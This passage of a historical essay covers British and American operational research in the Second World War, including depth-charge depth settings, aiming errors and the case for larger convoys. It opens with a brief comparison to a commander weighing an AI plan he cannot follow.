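# Counterintuitive Operations Research Advice in the Second World War, and What It Suggests About Trusting Superhuman AI Plans

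## How scientists came to advise commanders

Operational research is the scientific study of ongoing military operations to improve them. It developed in Britain between 1936 and 1942, when the Royal Air Force (RAF), and then the other British and American services, brought civilian scientists into their headquarters. Some of these civilians told experienced officers to do the opposite of what seemed sensible, such as setting depth charges shallower, putting more merchant ships into each convoy, and flying night bombers closer together. The officers sometimes followed this advice. A commander would face a similar difficulty if an AI system that outperformed his own staff gave him a plan and he could not follow its reasons.

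### From radar to the commands

The work began with radar. In 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and a small staff built experimental sets on a disused airfield on the Suffolk coast, and within a few months they could detect an aircraft nearly 40 miles away. This was of limited use until someone worked out how to get a fighter to an incoming aircraft in time. According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), a team of RAF officers and one scientist, Basil Dickins, began working on this problem at Biggin Hill in 1936. They spent up to two years on it, and Fighter Command, which defended Britain against air attack, adopted their method.

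At the air exercises of 1938, another small team, under E. C. Williams, studied how to turn the erratic reports of the coastal radar stations into a single picture that a controller could use. A. P. Rowe, who ran the radar research station, appears to have coined the term "operational research" for this work. Williams's team also had to judge the skill of the people at the sets, and found that RAF operators who had watched the sets for two or three hours a day over six months read them better than the scientists did.

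The team was so useful in the exercises of 1939 that Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked to keep a section permanently at his headquarters. Harold Larnder, a communications engineer, led it. Civilians were an odd choice for an operational headquarters, but hardly anyone in the RAF yet understood radar, and its technical officers cared more about the equipment than about the wider consequences of using it. Larnder's section grew into the first Operational Research Section (ORS), the name for a team of mostly civilian scientists at the headquarters of an RAF command. Its early members included physicists, engineers, several botanists, a man from an insurance company and a mineralogist who became an expert on aligning guns.

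Patrick Blackett, the best known of the wartime analysts, started with anti-aircraft gunnery. He was a physicist and former naval officer who had fought at Jutland in 1916, as Brian McCue notes in his review of *Blackett's War*, Stephen Budiansky's history of the subject. According to the International Churchill Society (2022), the general in charge of Anti-Aircraft Command admitted in 1940 that his guns were not doing very well, and the physiologist A. V. Hill introduced him to Blackett. Blackett's team spent the night raids on London at the gun sites. They found, among other things, that sloping ground and nearby metal huts were interfering with the radar that aimed the guns. The remedy was to lay mats of wire netting around the receiver.

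In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, which ran the RAF's air war at sea. Its main opponent was the U-boat, a German submarine that travelled mostly on the surface and dived to attack or escape. The command got an ORS in June. The physicist E. J. Williams (not the Williams of the radar exercises) joined it and succeeded Blackett as its head when Blackett left for the Admiralty. Bomber Command, which bombed Germany, got its section in September 1941, under Dickins. By then some in the Air Ministry and the War Cabinet had begun to doubt what the bombers were achieving, because reconnaissance photographs showed that oil plants the command claimed to have put out of action were still working.

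On 16 September 1941, Blackett explained to senior Admiralty staff what an operational research section was for. The talk led to his appointment that December as the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research, and his notes became *Scientists at the Operational Level* (Blackett, 1941), the paper that made the case for operational research as a whole. The Army built up sections of its own, and the Minister of Supply told the Commons in August 1942 that seven were at work in Britain and the Middle East (Hansard, 1942).

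The Americans followed quickly. In 1942 the US Navy, prompted by Blackett's paper, set up a group under Philip Morse, a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the U-boat war. That October two lawyers and four scientists arrived in England to form a section for the US Eighth Air Force, which bombed by day. Dickins's staff trained them. The Americans had recruited lawyers because they thought a man used to working with expert witnesses could master a new problem fast and write it up well. By the end of the war the US Navy's analysts had separate teams for submarines, air operations, anti-aircraft defence and landings from the sea (Operations Research Group, *ORG Summary Report*, 1945).

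British and American analysts worked differently. Blackett's people usually started by looking for regularities in the figures and developed a theory later, if at all. When Morse's team was shown a room full of reports on submarine actions, they asked for time to think before reading them and spent a week deriving a mathematical theory of search. But in McCue's view, the best questions in both countries came from the analysts themselves rather than from the services.

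All these groups were small. Coastal Command's section never had more than about 25 members, though six of them were or became Fellows of the Royal Society. In March 1945 about 200 scientific officers were doing operational research for RAF commands at home and overseas.

### What a section could and could not do

Blackett's paper, which the Air Ministry reprinted in its history, explains most clearly how the work was meant to be done. A section takes the records of some operation, for example all air attacks on U-boats in the past six months. It analyses them as quantitatively as it can and tries to explain the results, which for Blackett meant relating them numerically to the known performance of the weapons and the other facts of the operation. Only then does it consider what change of tactics might do better. He thought collecting the records was useful in itself, because operational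 staffs often did not know what they were achieving.

Blackett gave practical reasons for scientists to do this work inside a headquarters. They needed signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records, which were too secret to send to the research establishments. Officers could not easily do the analysis themselves, because the ablest held executive posts that left them no time for it, and few officers had training in probability or the theory of errors. A scientist could also discourage the habit of running the war, in Blackett's phrase, "by gusts of emotion".

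In practice a section could read almost everything and go almost anywhere. Its members visited squadrons, sat in on trials of new equipment, lectured to aircrew and occasionally flew on operations. Its head could see the commander-in-chief whenever he needed to. This access mattered because his civil service grade was equivalent only to wing commander, which made him junior to the heads of the staff branches he advised. Larnder, who by 1943 was running the Coastal Command section, compared it to a court jester, who could say things to the king that would be treason from anyone else. But blunt criticism had to stay within the command, and a report normally needed a covering letter from the Air Staff before it could go outside. Larnder also told his scientists to consult the serving officers while drafting, and to explain in each report how they had reached their findings and how reliable these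 were, so that a reader could judge them early on.

A section could not give orders, and it might not be heard if nobody invited it to the meeting. Coastal Command once decided, at a meeting where the ORS had no representative, to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. The Air Ministry later judged the decision almost certainly a mistake. The Americans made the division between advising and deciding a matter of principle. In *Methods of Operations Research*, the field's first textbook, Morse and Kimball (1951) described the purpose of operations research as giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding the operations under their control". They left it to the executive to weigh the numbers against politics, morale and tradition. They also thought that an analyst who moved into an executive post lost much of his value as an analyst.

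Formal independence did not guarantee that scientists would be candid with commanders. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked in the Bomber Command section as a young man, told Web of Stories that its only function was to find out what was going on and tell the commander what he was doing wrong, and that Dickins never did. The official history is much more favourable to Dickins, but its main sources were postwar accounts of the sections written for the Air Ministry, and such accounts are likely to flatter. It does caution that many successes came from scientists and staff officers working together, which makes it hard to say whose idea a given change was.

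### Where advice and experience parted

In this report, advice is counterintuitive if it contradicted standing doctrine or the stated belief of experienced officers. Coastal Command's operational research section gave plenty of such advice, and the Air Ministry described its early analyses as "often in direct conflict with accepted R.A.F. doctrine". But such advice was never the bulk of the work. Blackett wrote that the scientist very often concludes that the common-sense view is correct, and can then support it with numbers.

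Other good advice was merely something nobody had thought of, rather than something officers had believed was wrong. Morse and Kimball tell of an analyst who, on his first day with a field command, saw soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits at four tubs, two for washing and two for rinsing. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so he suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. Three men could then wash at once instead of two, and the single rinsing tub could just keep up. Capacity rose by half, and on most days no queue formed.

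When experienced people believed the reverse and were wrong, they were often judging by the wrong measure of success. Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and some ships received anti-aircraft guns and crews. Guns were scarce, and the crews, who had little training, shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. By that measure the guns hardly seemed worth installing, although they made the sailors feel safer, and the argument went on for nearly a year.

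Analysts then pointed out that the guns were there to protect the ship, so they should be judged by what happened to the ship. They compared vessels that had fired at their attackers with vessels that had no gun or had not used it. In low-level attacks, the bombing was markedly less accurate when the guns were firing, and ships were less than half as likely to be sunk. Dive-bombing attacks gave the same result. Gunners could spoil a pilot's aim without hitting the aircraft, and the figures settled the argument in favour of the guns.

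The comparison is not a clean experiment. A ship caught by surprise may never fire, and surprise probably helps the bomber too, so some of the difference may come from surprise rather than gunfire. Still, the effect was large, and the kill rate would have been the wrong measure even if the effect had been smaller. The sailors were right to feel safer with a gun aboard, even though others had wrongly judged the guns by their poor kill rate.

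With a sensible measure, analysts could also find that a device that worked was not worth fitting. Morse and Kimball describe the nets that some merchant ships hung out on booms to stop torpedoes. The nets stopped about 85 per cent of the German electric torpedoes and 20 per cent of the air-driven ones. U-boats carried the two types in a ratio of roughly 60 to 40, so the nets stopped about 59 per cent of the torpedoes that hit them. Because they covered only three-quarters of a ship's length, overall protection was about 44 per cent. The nets also slowed the ships down. By the time nearly 600 vessels had them, they had saved the equivalent of three or four ships and cargoes but had cost about twice the value of what they saved, so the analysts recommended fitting no more.

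Experience also misled people when data were systematically missing. Coastal Command's ORS reviewed every aircraft sighting of a U-boat up to May 1941. In nearly 40 per cent of cases the U-boat was already diving when the crew first saw it, and in a further 20 per cent only the periscope was showing. So at least 60 per cent had spotted the aircraft first. Others must have dived early enough not to be seen. Airmen therefore remembered a disproportionate number of U-boats with slow lookouts, which would make their approach seem stealthier than it was. In America, the mathematician Abraham Wald took up a related problem with damaged bombers, since only those that came back could be inspected.

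Some effects, such as the advantage of big convoys, were too large in scale or too rare for anyone to see from one ship or aircraft. Blackett gave a smaller example in his 1941 paper, in which calculation shows weapon A to be 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but A has two successes in action and B has four. For rare and independent successes the Poisson distribution applies: where the average number is *m*, the chance of exactly *x* is e^(−m) m^x / x!. If crews used both weapons equally often and A really is 50 per cent more efficient, each success has a chance of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, of belonging to A, and the chance that A gets two or fewer of the six is about 18 per cent. The record is therefore weak evidence about which weapon is better, and a single squadron might have had far fewer than six successes to judge by.

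Air crews had little chance to learn from experience how best to attack U-boats. A crew might fly several hundred hours before sighting one, and the sighting lasted only minutes. The radar operators who had outdone the scientists in 1938, by contrast, had practised every day. "There was no such thing as an experienced antisubmarine air crew," said Morse, quoted by HistoryNet, and he concluded that only a group with all the reports could work out which tactics were best.

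## Setting depth charges to explode near the surface

Coastal Command's best-known scientific advice was about how to attack a U-boat once a crew had found one. The aircraft's main weapon was the depth charge, a container of explosive with a fuse that water pressure set off at a chosen depth. Crews normally dropped several in sequence along the line of flight, in a row called a stick. The lethal radius, the distance within which an explosion would almost certainly sink a U-boat, was only 15 to 20 feet for the 250-pound charge of 1941. Yet in the first two years of the war, according to the RAF's official history, crews who relied on water pressure usually set their charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet.

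### Why officers set them deep

The deep setting made sense for a typical attack, because a U-boat that saw an aircraft in time dived. An aircraft flying at 150 knots takes two minutes to cover five nautical miles, so a boat whose lookouts spotted it at that distance had time to get well under. McCue notes that, on average, about 50 seconds passed between the boat disappearing and the aircraft arriving overhead. According to Lancaster University's account of the work, officers estimated how deep a boat could go between sighting the aircraft and the charges exploding, and set the charges to that depth. Because a submerged boat could also turn or change speed, they spread the charges widely.

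They were right about the average encounter, since most boats did see the aircraft first. But the attacks hardly ever worked. The historian Colin Baxter (2021) counts two U-boats sunk in 215 attacks up to May 1941, a success rate of about 1 per cent. Assessors thought another 2½ per cent of attacks had probably sunk the boat and 15 per cent had done some damage.

### Williams's reply

In 1941 E. J. Williams, of Coastal Command's operational research section, examined how long each U-boat had been out of sight when an aircraft dropped its depth charges. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been under for less than 15 seconds. The existing, deeper setting suited the other 60 per cent, but Williams argued that those U-boats were hardly worth attacking because the aircrew could no longer tell where they were.

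US Navy analysts later calculated how fast this uncertainty grows. *Attacks by Aircraft*, a chapter of *Report No. 51*, their review of the antisubmarine war in the Atlantic, considers a German 500-ton boat moving at 3 to 7 knots and free to turn. The area it might occupy stays very small for the first 15 seconds, then grows quickly, reaching about 270,000 square feet after a minute. A stick of four charges could sink a boat anywhere within about 30,000 square feet, so it would cover only about a ninth of the possible area even if every charge burst at the right depth, which the crew did not know. The companion chapter, *Attacks by Surface Craft*, attributes much of this growth to evasion. The area added by a boat's turns and changes of speed increases roughly as the cube of the time since anyone last located it, so doubling the delay makes that part eight times as large.

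Williams estimated that a boat on the surface or just below it was about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer. A charge set for 100 feet could not hurt such a boat. The American figures put the centre of a surfaced boat's pressure hull 6½ feet down. If the hull had a radius of about 7 feet and the charge a lethal radius of 17½ feet, the charge had to burst within 24½ feet of the hull's centre line. A charge bursting at 100 feet, directly underneath, was 93½ feet from the centre line, nearly four times that distance. At 25 feet, it was 18½ feet below the centre line and could be up to √(24.5² − 18.5²), or about 16 feet, to either side and still sink the boat.

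A charge set to explode at 25 feet could not reach a hull centred more than about 50 feet down, so Williams was proposing to give up on most of the boats that crews attacked in order to have a real chance against the rest. He also wanted the charges closer together, because they no longer needed to cover a wide area. Baxter reports that Williams expected the two changes to raise kills from 1 or 2 per cent of attacks to between 10 and 20 per cent.

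A more powerful charge would also have helped, though no practicable explosive had the lethal radius of nearly 90 feet needed to reach a surfaced boat from a depth of 100 feet. The section argued for better explosives on the grounds that, if a boat may be anywhere in a large volume of water, the chance of catching it is proportional to the volume of the lethal sphere, and so to the cube of the lethal radius. Increasing the radius by 20 per cent multiplies the volume by 1.2³, or 1.73, which the section rounded to a gain of some 75 per cent in kills.

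The rule exaggerates the gain against the boats Williams most wanted to hit, because the attacking crew already knows the depth of a boat on the surface. In the example above, increasing the lethal radius by 20 per cent widens the strip in which a charge kills a surfaced boat from about 32 feet to 42, an increase of only 31 per cent. That would still help, but it could not replace a shallower setting.

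### The wait for a 25-foot pistol

Much of this had been written down earlier. Williams cited a December 1939 paper, apparently by an analysis section attached to an RAF armament group, which stressed that many U-boats were on or near the surface when attacked and that attacking those long submerged would achieve little. The settings stayed deep even though, according to the official history, the Coastal Command staff also knew how important surfaced targets were.

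One explanation for the earlier paper's lack of effect is that aircrews in 1939 had no charge that could do serious damage, so advice about where a charge should burst was of little use to them. Coastal Command's main anti-submarine weapon was then a 100-pound bomb. That same December, one of the command's aircraft attacked a British submarine, HMS *Snapper*, by mistake, and a direct hit on the base of the conning tower broke four light bulbs. The command got its first depth charges, 700 of them, from the Admiralty in August 1940.

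Williams's report fared better. In the summer of 1941 the Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Committee accepted it and, according to Baxter, had the setting reduced from 100 feet to 50 as a first step. Lancaster University dates the 50-foot setting to the end of 1941. The official history omits this step and records only that charges could not explode shallower than 100 feet when Williams wrote, and that a pistol able to fire at 25 feet appeared in July 1942. But American aircraft also commonly used 50 feet when the United States entered the war, so the interim setting is hard to doubt. All the accounts date the 25-foot setting to the summer of 1942.

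The interim setting probably achieved little. Because of errors in the fuses, a charge set for 50 feet might burst at about 65. With the same assumed hull and lethal radius, a charge at 65 feet cannot reach a hull centred less than about 40 feet down. The American analysts put a boat at that depth 15 seconds after it submerged, so nearly every boat that Williams wanted crews to attack would have been out of reach. The authorities accepted the advice in 1941, but crews could not properly follow it for another year.

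Getting the better explosive took almost as long. Torpex, a mixture of TNT, aluminium powder and a newer explosive called RDX, was about 50 per cent more powerful underwater than the filling it replaced. Sir Philip Joubert, who had taken over Coastal Command in June 1941, asked the Air Ministry for RDX that September and learned there was none to spare. Bomber Command also wanted it. Blackett, by then at the Admiralty, urged Joubert's staff to keep pressing the Ministry for some of the supply intended for "their big and beautiful bombs".

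The Admiralty found enough Torpex for 260 charges a month, about as many as the command was using, which left nothing for a reserve. The first Torpex charges arrived in April 1942, and by June the command was getting 600 a month. Captain George Creasy, the Admiralty's director of anti-submarine warfare, wrote that if the command had used Torpex and the 25-foot setting over the previous six months, a large proportion of the boats listed as seriously damaged would have sunk.

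### How much the shallow setting achieved

Blackett wrote after the war that captured U-boat crews thought the British had introduced a much more powerful explosive, when all they had done was turn an adjuster from the 100-foot mark to the 25-foot mark. Baxter points out that the prisoners were right, since Torpex, which Blackett himself had pressed for, had come into use at about the same time. But the simpler version, which credits only the depth setting, has lasted. McCue summarizes the episode by saying that the command adopted Williams's recommendations and successful attacks increased greatly.

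The figures rose much more slowly than that suggests.

| Period | Attacks counted | Share that sank the U-boat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| War to mid-1941 | All | About 1% definitely, 2½% more probably | Official history, Baxter |
| Mid-1942, with Torpex | Joubert's estimate | 6% | Baxter |
| Second half of 1942 | All | 7% | Lancaster University |
| Early 1943 | The section's own baseline | 19% | Official history |
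| July to October 1943 | On visible boats | 30% | Baxter |
| 1944 | On visible boats | About 40% | Official history |

The rows do not all count the same thing, and attacks on visible boats succeeded more often than attacks in general. Even so, there was no sudden leap. Going by definite sinkings, the success rate had risen about sevenfold by the second half of 1942. If the probable sinkings of 1941 were real, it had only doubled. Either way, the rise took more than a year from Williams's report, and the rate was still below the 10 to 20 per cent he had forecast. Timothy Walton, in his study of the section's work, gives a figure as high as 60 per cent for the few boats that aircraft caught on the surface in the last months of the war, nearly four years after the report.

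The number of U-boats sunk also rose because aircraft made more attacks. Baxter credits Coastal Command aircraft with 15 sinkings in the second half of 1942. If 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat, the command made about 210 attacks in those six months, roughly as many as in the whole war up to May 1941.

Torpex and the 25-foot pistol arrived within about three months of each other, so a comparison of results before and after cannot separate their effects. Joubert thought the change of setting had probably done at least as much as the explosive. The geometry suggests that he was right, at least for boats on the surface. The American analysts put the lethal radius of their own 350-pound charge at 17½ feet with TNT and 22 feet with Torpex. A charge exploding at 100 feet would therefore have been well out of range of a surfaced boat, even with Torpex. At 25 feet a kill was possible, and Torpex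 widened the lethal strip by about 40 per cent.

American crews provide some direct evidence. In the second half of 1942, 39 of their attacks still used the 50-foot setting. Only one of these (3 per cent) sank or probably damaged a boat, compared with 11 per cent of all attacks in the period. The sample is small, though, and squadrons that were slow to change the setting may have been behind in other ways too.

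Faulty American pistols provide a better test of how much depth mattered. When set for 25 feet, they fired at anything from 27 to 64 feet, and at about 40 on average, while British pistols fired close to the right depth. With about six charges, British attacks on visible boats sank 37 per cent, where theory predicted 51. American attacks succeeded 33 per cent of the time, where theory predicted 54, even though the analysts had counted damaged boats as successes to compensate for including some attacks on submerged boats. Across all stick sizes, the American charge achieved a little over half of what theory predicted, and the British charge came close to the prediction. The two forces differed in more than their pistols, but this is the pattern one would expect if depth mattered as much as Williams thought.

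The same American records also show how a rising success rate can mislead. Between the second half of 1942 and the first seven months of 1943, the share of attacks that sank or probably sank a boat rose from 5 to 15 per cent, but against fully surfaced boats it hardly moved, from 24 to 23 per cent. Crews were catching more boats on the surface, in 52 of 150 attacks in the later period compared with 17 of 167 in the earlier one. Across both periods, none of the 43 attacks on boats that had been down for more than 30 seconds achieved even probable damage, so Williams had been right about which boats to attack. But some of the later British improvement must also have come from finding more boats on the surface, particularly once U-boat crews started staying up to fight in the spring of 1943.

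### A bigger bomb or better aim

By August 1942 Joubert had both Torpex and the shallow setting, but he was "more and more disappointed", having been confident of at least 20 per cent kills. His staff concluded that the 250-pound charge was too weak and that its lethal radius was far smaller than the 19 feet the scientists claimed. Joubert had asked for a larger weapon before the first Torpex charges reached his squadrons, and this became the 600-pound bomb, which the command chose to develop without consulting the section. The scientists insisted that the real problem was aim, and they wanted to keep dropping larger numbers of small charges.

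Both sides accepted that few attacks succeeded, but they disagreed about how accurate the crews were. The Air Staff believed the airmen, who said they usually dropped their charges within about 20 yards of the target along the line of flight and within 10 yards to either side.

A worked example in *Attacks by Aircraft* shows how much the chance of a kill depended on aiming accuracy. Four TNT charges, dropped 40 feet apart by an aircraft crossing the boat at right angles, will sink it if its centre lies within an area measuring 160 feet in range and 190 feet in line. The analysts assumed normally distributed errors with a probable error, the distance within which half of all attempts fall, of 120 feet in range and 65 in line. The chance of being close enough is then 0.35 in range and 0.68 in line, which multiply to a 24 per cent chance of a kill. With the probable errors of 60 and 30 feet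 that the airmen claimed, the same calculation gives about 61 per cent. With errors of 165 and 82 feet, close to what photographs later showed, it gives about 14 per cent.

An officer who trusted his crews and saw 6 or 7 per cent of attacks succeed therefore had good reason to suspect the depth charge. Joubert had also heard that one of his aircraft had attacked another British submarine, HMS *Talisman*, while she was on the surface, apparently accurately, and that she had carried on undisturbed to the Mediterranean. Captain C. F. Clarke, Creasy's successor at the Admiralty, corrected him. *Talisman* had been 47 feet down, the charges had fallen across her stern, and she had needed at least 14 days of repairs.

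The 600-pound bomb had only a small advantage over the depth charge against a surfaced boat. Coastal Command put the bomb's lethal radius at 28 feet and the depth charge's at 19. By the cube rule, the bomb therefore had 3.2 times the lethal volume for 2.4 times the weight. But it could only be set to explode at 35 feet, while the depth charge could be set to 25. With the hull assumed earlier, the depth charge could fall about 18 feet to either side of a surfaced boat and still kill it, and the bomb only about 20. An aircraft carried fewer than half as many bombs as depth charges.

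The bomb did have a better chance against boats that had just gone under. Overall, though, the American analysts also found that 350-pound bombs did markedly better than 650-pound bombs for the same total weight. The British 250-pound charge, which they put at 265 pounds, did slightly better still.

The bomb was used too little for its service record to settle much. Slessor, Joubert's successor, credited it with a single U-boat in 1943, and by the end of the war Coastal Command had used it in only 28 attacks, compared with 1,170 for the Torpex charge. A 1944 assessment of photographs gave more direct evidence that the Air Staff had underrated the smaller Torpex charge. It suggested that a pair of these charges on either side of a hull might be lethal at up to 42 feet.

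### What the photographs showed

Analysts needed photographs to settle the question of aim. Some aircraft carried a vertically mounted camera with a mirror that turned its view towards the horizon, so that it could photograph the explosions as the aircraft flew on. Analysts projected each picture back through a lens of the same focal length and tilted it until the horizon was level, which gave them a plan of the attack. They took the scale from something in the picture, such as part of the U-boat or the height of the plumes. The method was rough, and even in the summer of 1943 only about a quarter of attacks produced a photograph that analysts could measure reasonably accurately. Attacks along the U-boat's course often produced no usable photograph, because the plumes hid the boat.

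These limits hardly affected the main finding. The errors were 50 to 60 yards in range and about half that in line, nearly three times what the airmen had claimed. The errors were also systematic. When the analysts plotted all the sticks on one diagram, the centre of the pattern lay about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower.

The crews had been following their training and tactical orders, which both stressed aiming ahead of the boat to allow for its movement while the charges fell. The command's later standing orders, transcribed by the forum member k9kiwi in *Coastal Command Tactical Instruction 41*, show that the correct allowance was small. A diving U-boat made about 10 feet a second, and a charge took about 5 seconds from release to explosion, so the boat moved about 50 feet. The average stick was landing 180 feet too far forward. By the American estimate, a TNT charge was lethal no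 more than 95 feet ahead of the hull's centre, so an aircraft that crossed the boat's course 180 feet ahead would miss it completely.

The new orders told a pilot who could still see the conning tower to aim straight at it, even though in theory the stick would then fall 50 feet behind. Accepting that known error was much better than relying on a correction that crews made so badly. Once crews stopped aiming too far ahead, the photographs showed that they tended to release late and overshoot. The problem was worst in Liberators and Catalinas, whose pilots lost sight of the U-boat beneath them before release. A British study of 43 photographed attacks on visible boats from March to October 1943 still found an average range error of 141 feet and a mean overshoot of 86 feet.

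The section then used these measured errors to calculate how far apart the charges should be. Williams had wanted closer spacing in 1941, but his successors now recommended increasing it from 36 feet to 100, and predicted that kills would rise from 19 per cent of attacks to 26. Coastal Command accepted the recommendation in March 1943, the month after Sir John Slessor replaced Joubert, and sent out the section's report as a tactical memorandum.

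Widening the stick improves an attack along the boat's course, though it seems odd at first because it leaves gaps. The American lethal area is 190 feet long but only 40 feet wide, so an aircraft that crosses a boat at right angles with charges 100 feet apart may drop one on either side and miss. Along the boat's course, however, each charge covers 190 feet. Six charges 36 feet apart overlap heavily and cover 370 feet, while six charges 100 feet apart cover 690 feet without a gap. With the errors the American analysts assumed, the wider spacing raises the chance of a kill along the boat's course from about 32 per cent to 46 and lowers the chance at right angles from about 31 to 25. The orders told pilots to attack as nearly as they could along the boat's course.

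The 100-foot spacing was not critical. The American analysts recommended about 75 feet for their own 350-pound TNT charge in attacks from any direction, and found that moderate departures from this reduced effectiveness only slightly. The best spacing also depended on how well the crew could aim. Instruction 41 kept 100 feet for charges released by eye but specified 60 feet for a stick of six dropped with a low-level bombsight, because a crew that aimed more accurately had less need to spread its charges.

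Between July and October 1943 the success rate reached 30 per cent, above the section's forecast of 26. This does not confirm the forecast, because by then more U-boats were staying on the surface to fight and crews were practising much harder. In Coastal Command's figures for May to December 1943, bomb aimers who had dropped more than ten practice bombs in the previous month made bad attacks 15 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those who had dropped fewer. Keener crews may well have practised more, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that practice itself helped.

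The scientists were less successful in choosing a bombsight. In 1941 they put much work into one unofficial design, which failed because it suited only one height and was too sensitive to errors in that height. They were pessimistic about another, the Mark III, which became the only successful visual sight for low-level bombing. Even so, crews who released depth charges by eye sank more U-boats than crews who used a bombsight.

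## Sailing fewer and larger convoys

Coastal Command had to wait a year for the equipment it needed to follow Williams's advice, but Blackett's best-known advice to the Admiralty needed no new equipment. In early 1943 he recommended sailing the same merchant ships in fewer, larger convoys, although the Royal Navy believed smaller convoys were safer.

A convoy is a group of merchant ships sailing together, guarded by warships called escorts. By then the argument was about how many ships should sail together, because the Navy no longer doubted that convoys worked. In early 1942, in the part of the Atlantic under American control, each month U-boats sank about 20 per cent of the ships that sailed alone and 4 per cent of those in convoy, according to *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, another chapter of the US Navy's *Report No. 51*.

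### Why the Admiralty preferred smaller convoys

The Admiralty thought large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It considered about 40 merchant ships the best number and did not allow more than 60, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The site's account closely follows Blackett's own, "Operational Research: Recollections of Problems Studied" (1953).

There were sensible reasons to prefer small convoys. A large convoy exposed more ships at once to any U-boat that found it, and McCue suspects that some officers still feared concentrating ships in one place, as they had when they opposed convoys altogether. A convoy also sails at the speed of its slowest ship, so a small one can often go faster. *Coastal Command's Operational Research Section (CC-ORS)* (2019) adds that people expected small convoys to be harder for U-boats to detect. Large convoys were also harder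 to control. The ships kept radio silence, so the commodore's orders had to be passed from ship to ship by visual signal, and merchant crews often relayed them badly.

The Admiralty's rule of thumb was that a convoy of N merchant ships should have at least 3 + N/10 escorts, which meant at least five for a convoy of 20 and nine for a convoy of 60. The rule was based on the assumption that this would make convoys of every size about equally safe, though nobody seemed to know where the rule had come from.

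Blackett noticed that the rule did not fit the belief that small convoys were safer. Three convoys of 20 ships had 15 escorts between them. If they sailed together, they would keep all 15, six more than the rule required for a convoy of 60. Anyone who trusted the rule should therefore have expected the combined convoy to be safer than the three separate ones.

### Losses in large and small convoys

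Blackett's team used two years of records to compare convoys of fewer than 40 ships with convoys of more than 40. The smaller convoys averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 per cent of them. The larger ones averaged 54 ships and lost 1.1 per cent. Large convoys therefore lost an average of 0.6 of a ship each, compared with 0.8 for small convoys, even though they had 22 more ships on average.

A comparison like this can mislead if the larger convoys also differed in other ways, such as speed. On northerly routes between October 1942 and early May 1943, the American analysts counted 1.9 ships sunk per slow convoy and 1.3 per fast one. If Blackett's larger convoys tended to be faster, or to sail in quieter months, some of their advantage came from speed or timing rather than size.

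The Americans did their own analysis of convoy size, using 42 wolf-pack attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942. Wolf packs were groups of U-boats that gathered when one of them reported a convoy. The last column here is calculated from the Americans' averages.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Pack attacks | Average escorts | Ships sunk per attack | Ships sunk per attacking U-boat | Share of convoy sunk per attack |
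|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 15–24 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 0.9 | About 10% |
| 55 or more | 2 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 14% |

The number of ships sunk hardly changed with convoy size, across convoys of 15 to 54 ships. But the samples are small, and the top and bottom rows together cover only three attacks. The analysts conceded that the losses were too few for unquestionable statistical significance. The table also leaves out convoys that escaped attack, so it can't show whether packs attacked large convoys more often.

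A second American comparison dealt with that problem by covering 114 convoys that crossed one stretch of the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943, whether or not U-boats attacked them. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships, while convoys of 30 to 49 and convoys of 50 to 69 both averaged 1.0. All three groups had between six and seven escorts. A ship in the largest convoys therefore ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest. These averages exclude stragglers, the ships that fell behind, so they would make large convoys look safer than they were if more ships straggled from them. The analysts thought this effect was small, because ships mostly fell behind when their engines broke down.

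Size did affect the number of sinkings in very small convoys. American submarines sank an average of 0.23 ships per lone Japanese merchant ship in their records, 0.45 per convoy of four and 1.07 per convoy of ten. But the share of ships lost still fell, from 23 per cent for lone ships to about 11 per cent for convoys of either size.

None of these figures covered convoys of 80 or 100 ships, so the analysts needed a reason to think the pattern would continue at those sizes before recommending such large convoys.

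### Why the number sunk hardly rose with size

Blackett's team divided a merchant ship's risk into the chance that a U-boat sighted its convoy, the chance that the U-boat then got past the escorts, and the chance that, once inside, it sank that particular ship.

The team found that U-boats sighted large and small convoys almost equally often. The American analysts thought a large convoy was somewhat easier to find, mainly because of smoke, which a U-boat could see up to 40 miles away. A single ship might make smoke only a tenth of the time, but in a large convoy at least one ship usually did. Under plausible assumptions, a U-boat would sight a lone ship at 6 miles on average, a convoy of 8 at 11 miles and a convoy of 64 at 23 miles.

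Allowing for radar and underwater sound as well, the Americans assumed that detection range grew as the cube root of the number of ships. U-boats would then find a convoy of 64 ships four times as easily as a lone ship. But 64 ships sailing separately would give them 64 targets to find, so sailing them in one convoy would cut the number of contacts to a sixteenth.

Once inside the escort screen, a U-boat had more targets than it could attack. In an American example, a U-boat 2,000 yards to the side of a convoy fires four torpedoes at random. The chance that a torpedo hits a ship as it passes through one column is the length of a ship, 140 yards, divided by the 800-yard spacing between ships, or 17.5 per cent. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards can pass through three columns, so its chance of a hit is 1 − (1 − 0.175)³, or 44 per cent. Four torpedoes score 1.76 hits on average and sink one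 ship or slightly more. Adding columns on the far side makes no difference, because the torpedoes cannot reach them. Bomber Command grouped its night bombers into a stream for a similar reason, since a defender can deal with only so many targets at once.

A U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter. If four equal convoys combine and pool their escorts, the new convoy covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter. It has four times as many escorts to guard that perimeter, so there are twice as many per mile. If a U-boat's chance of getting through is inversely proportional to the number of escorts per mile, that chance halves.

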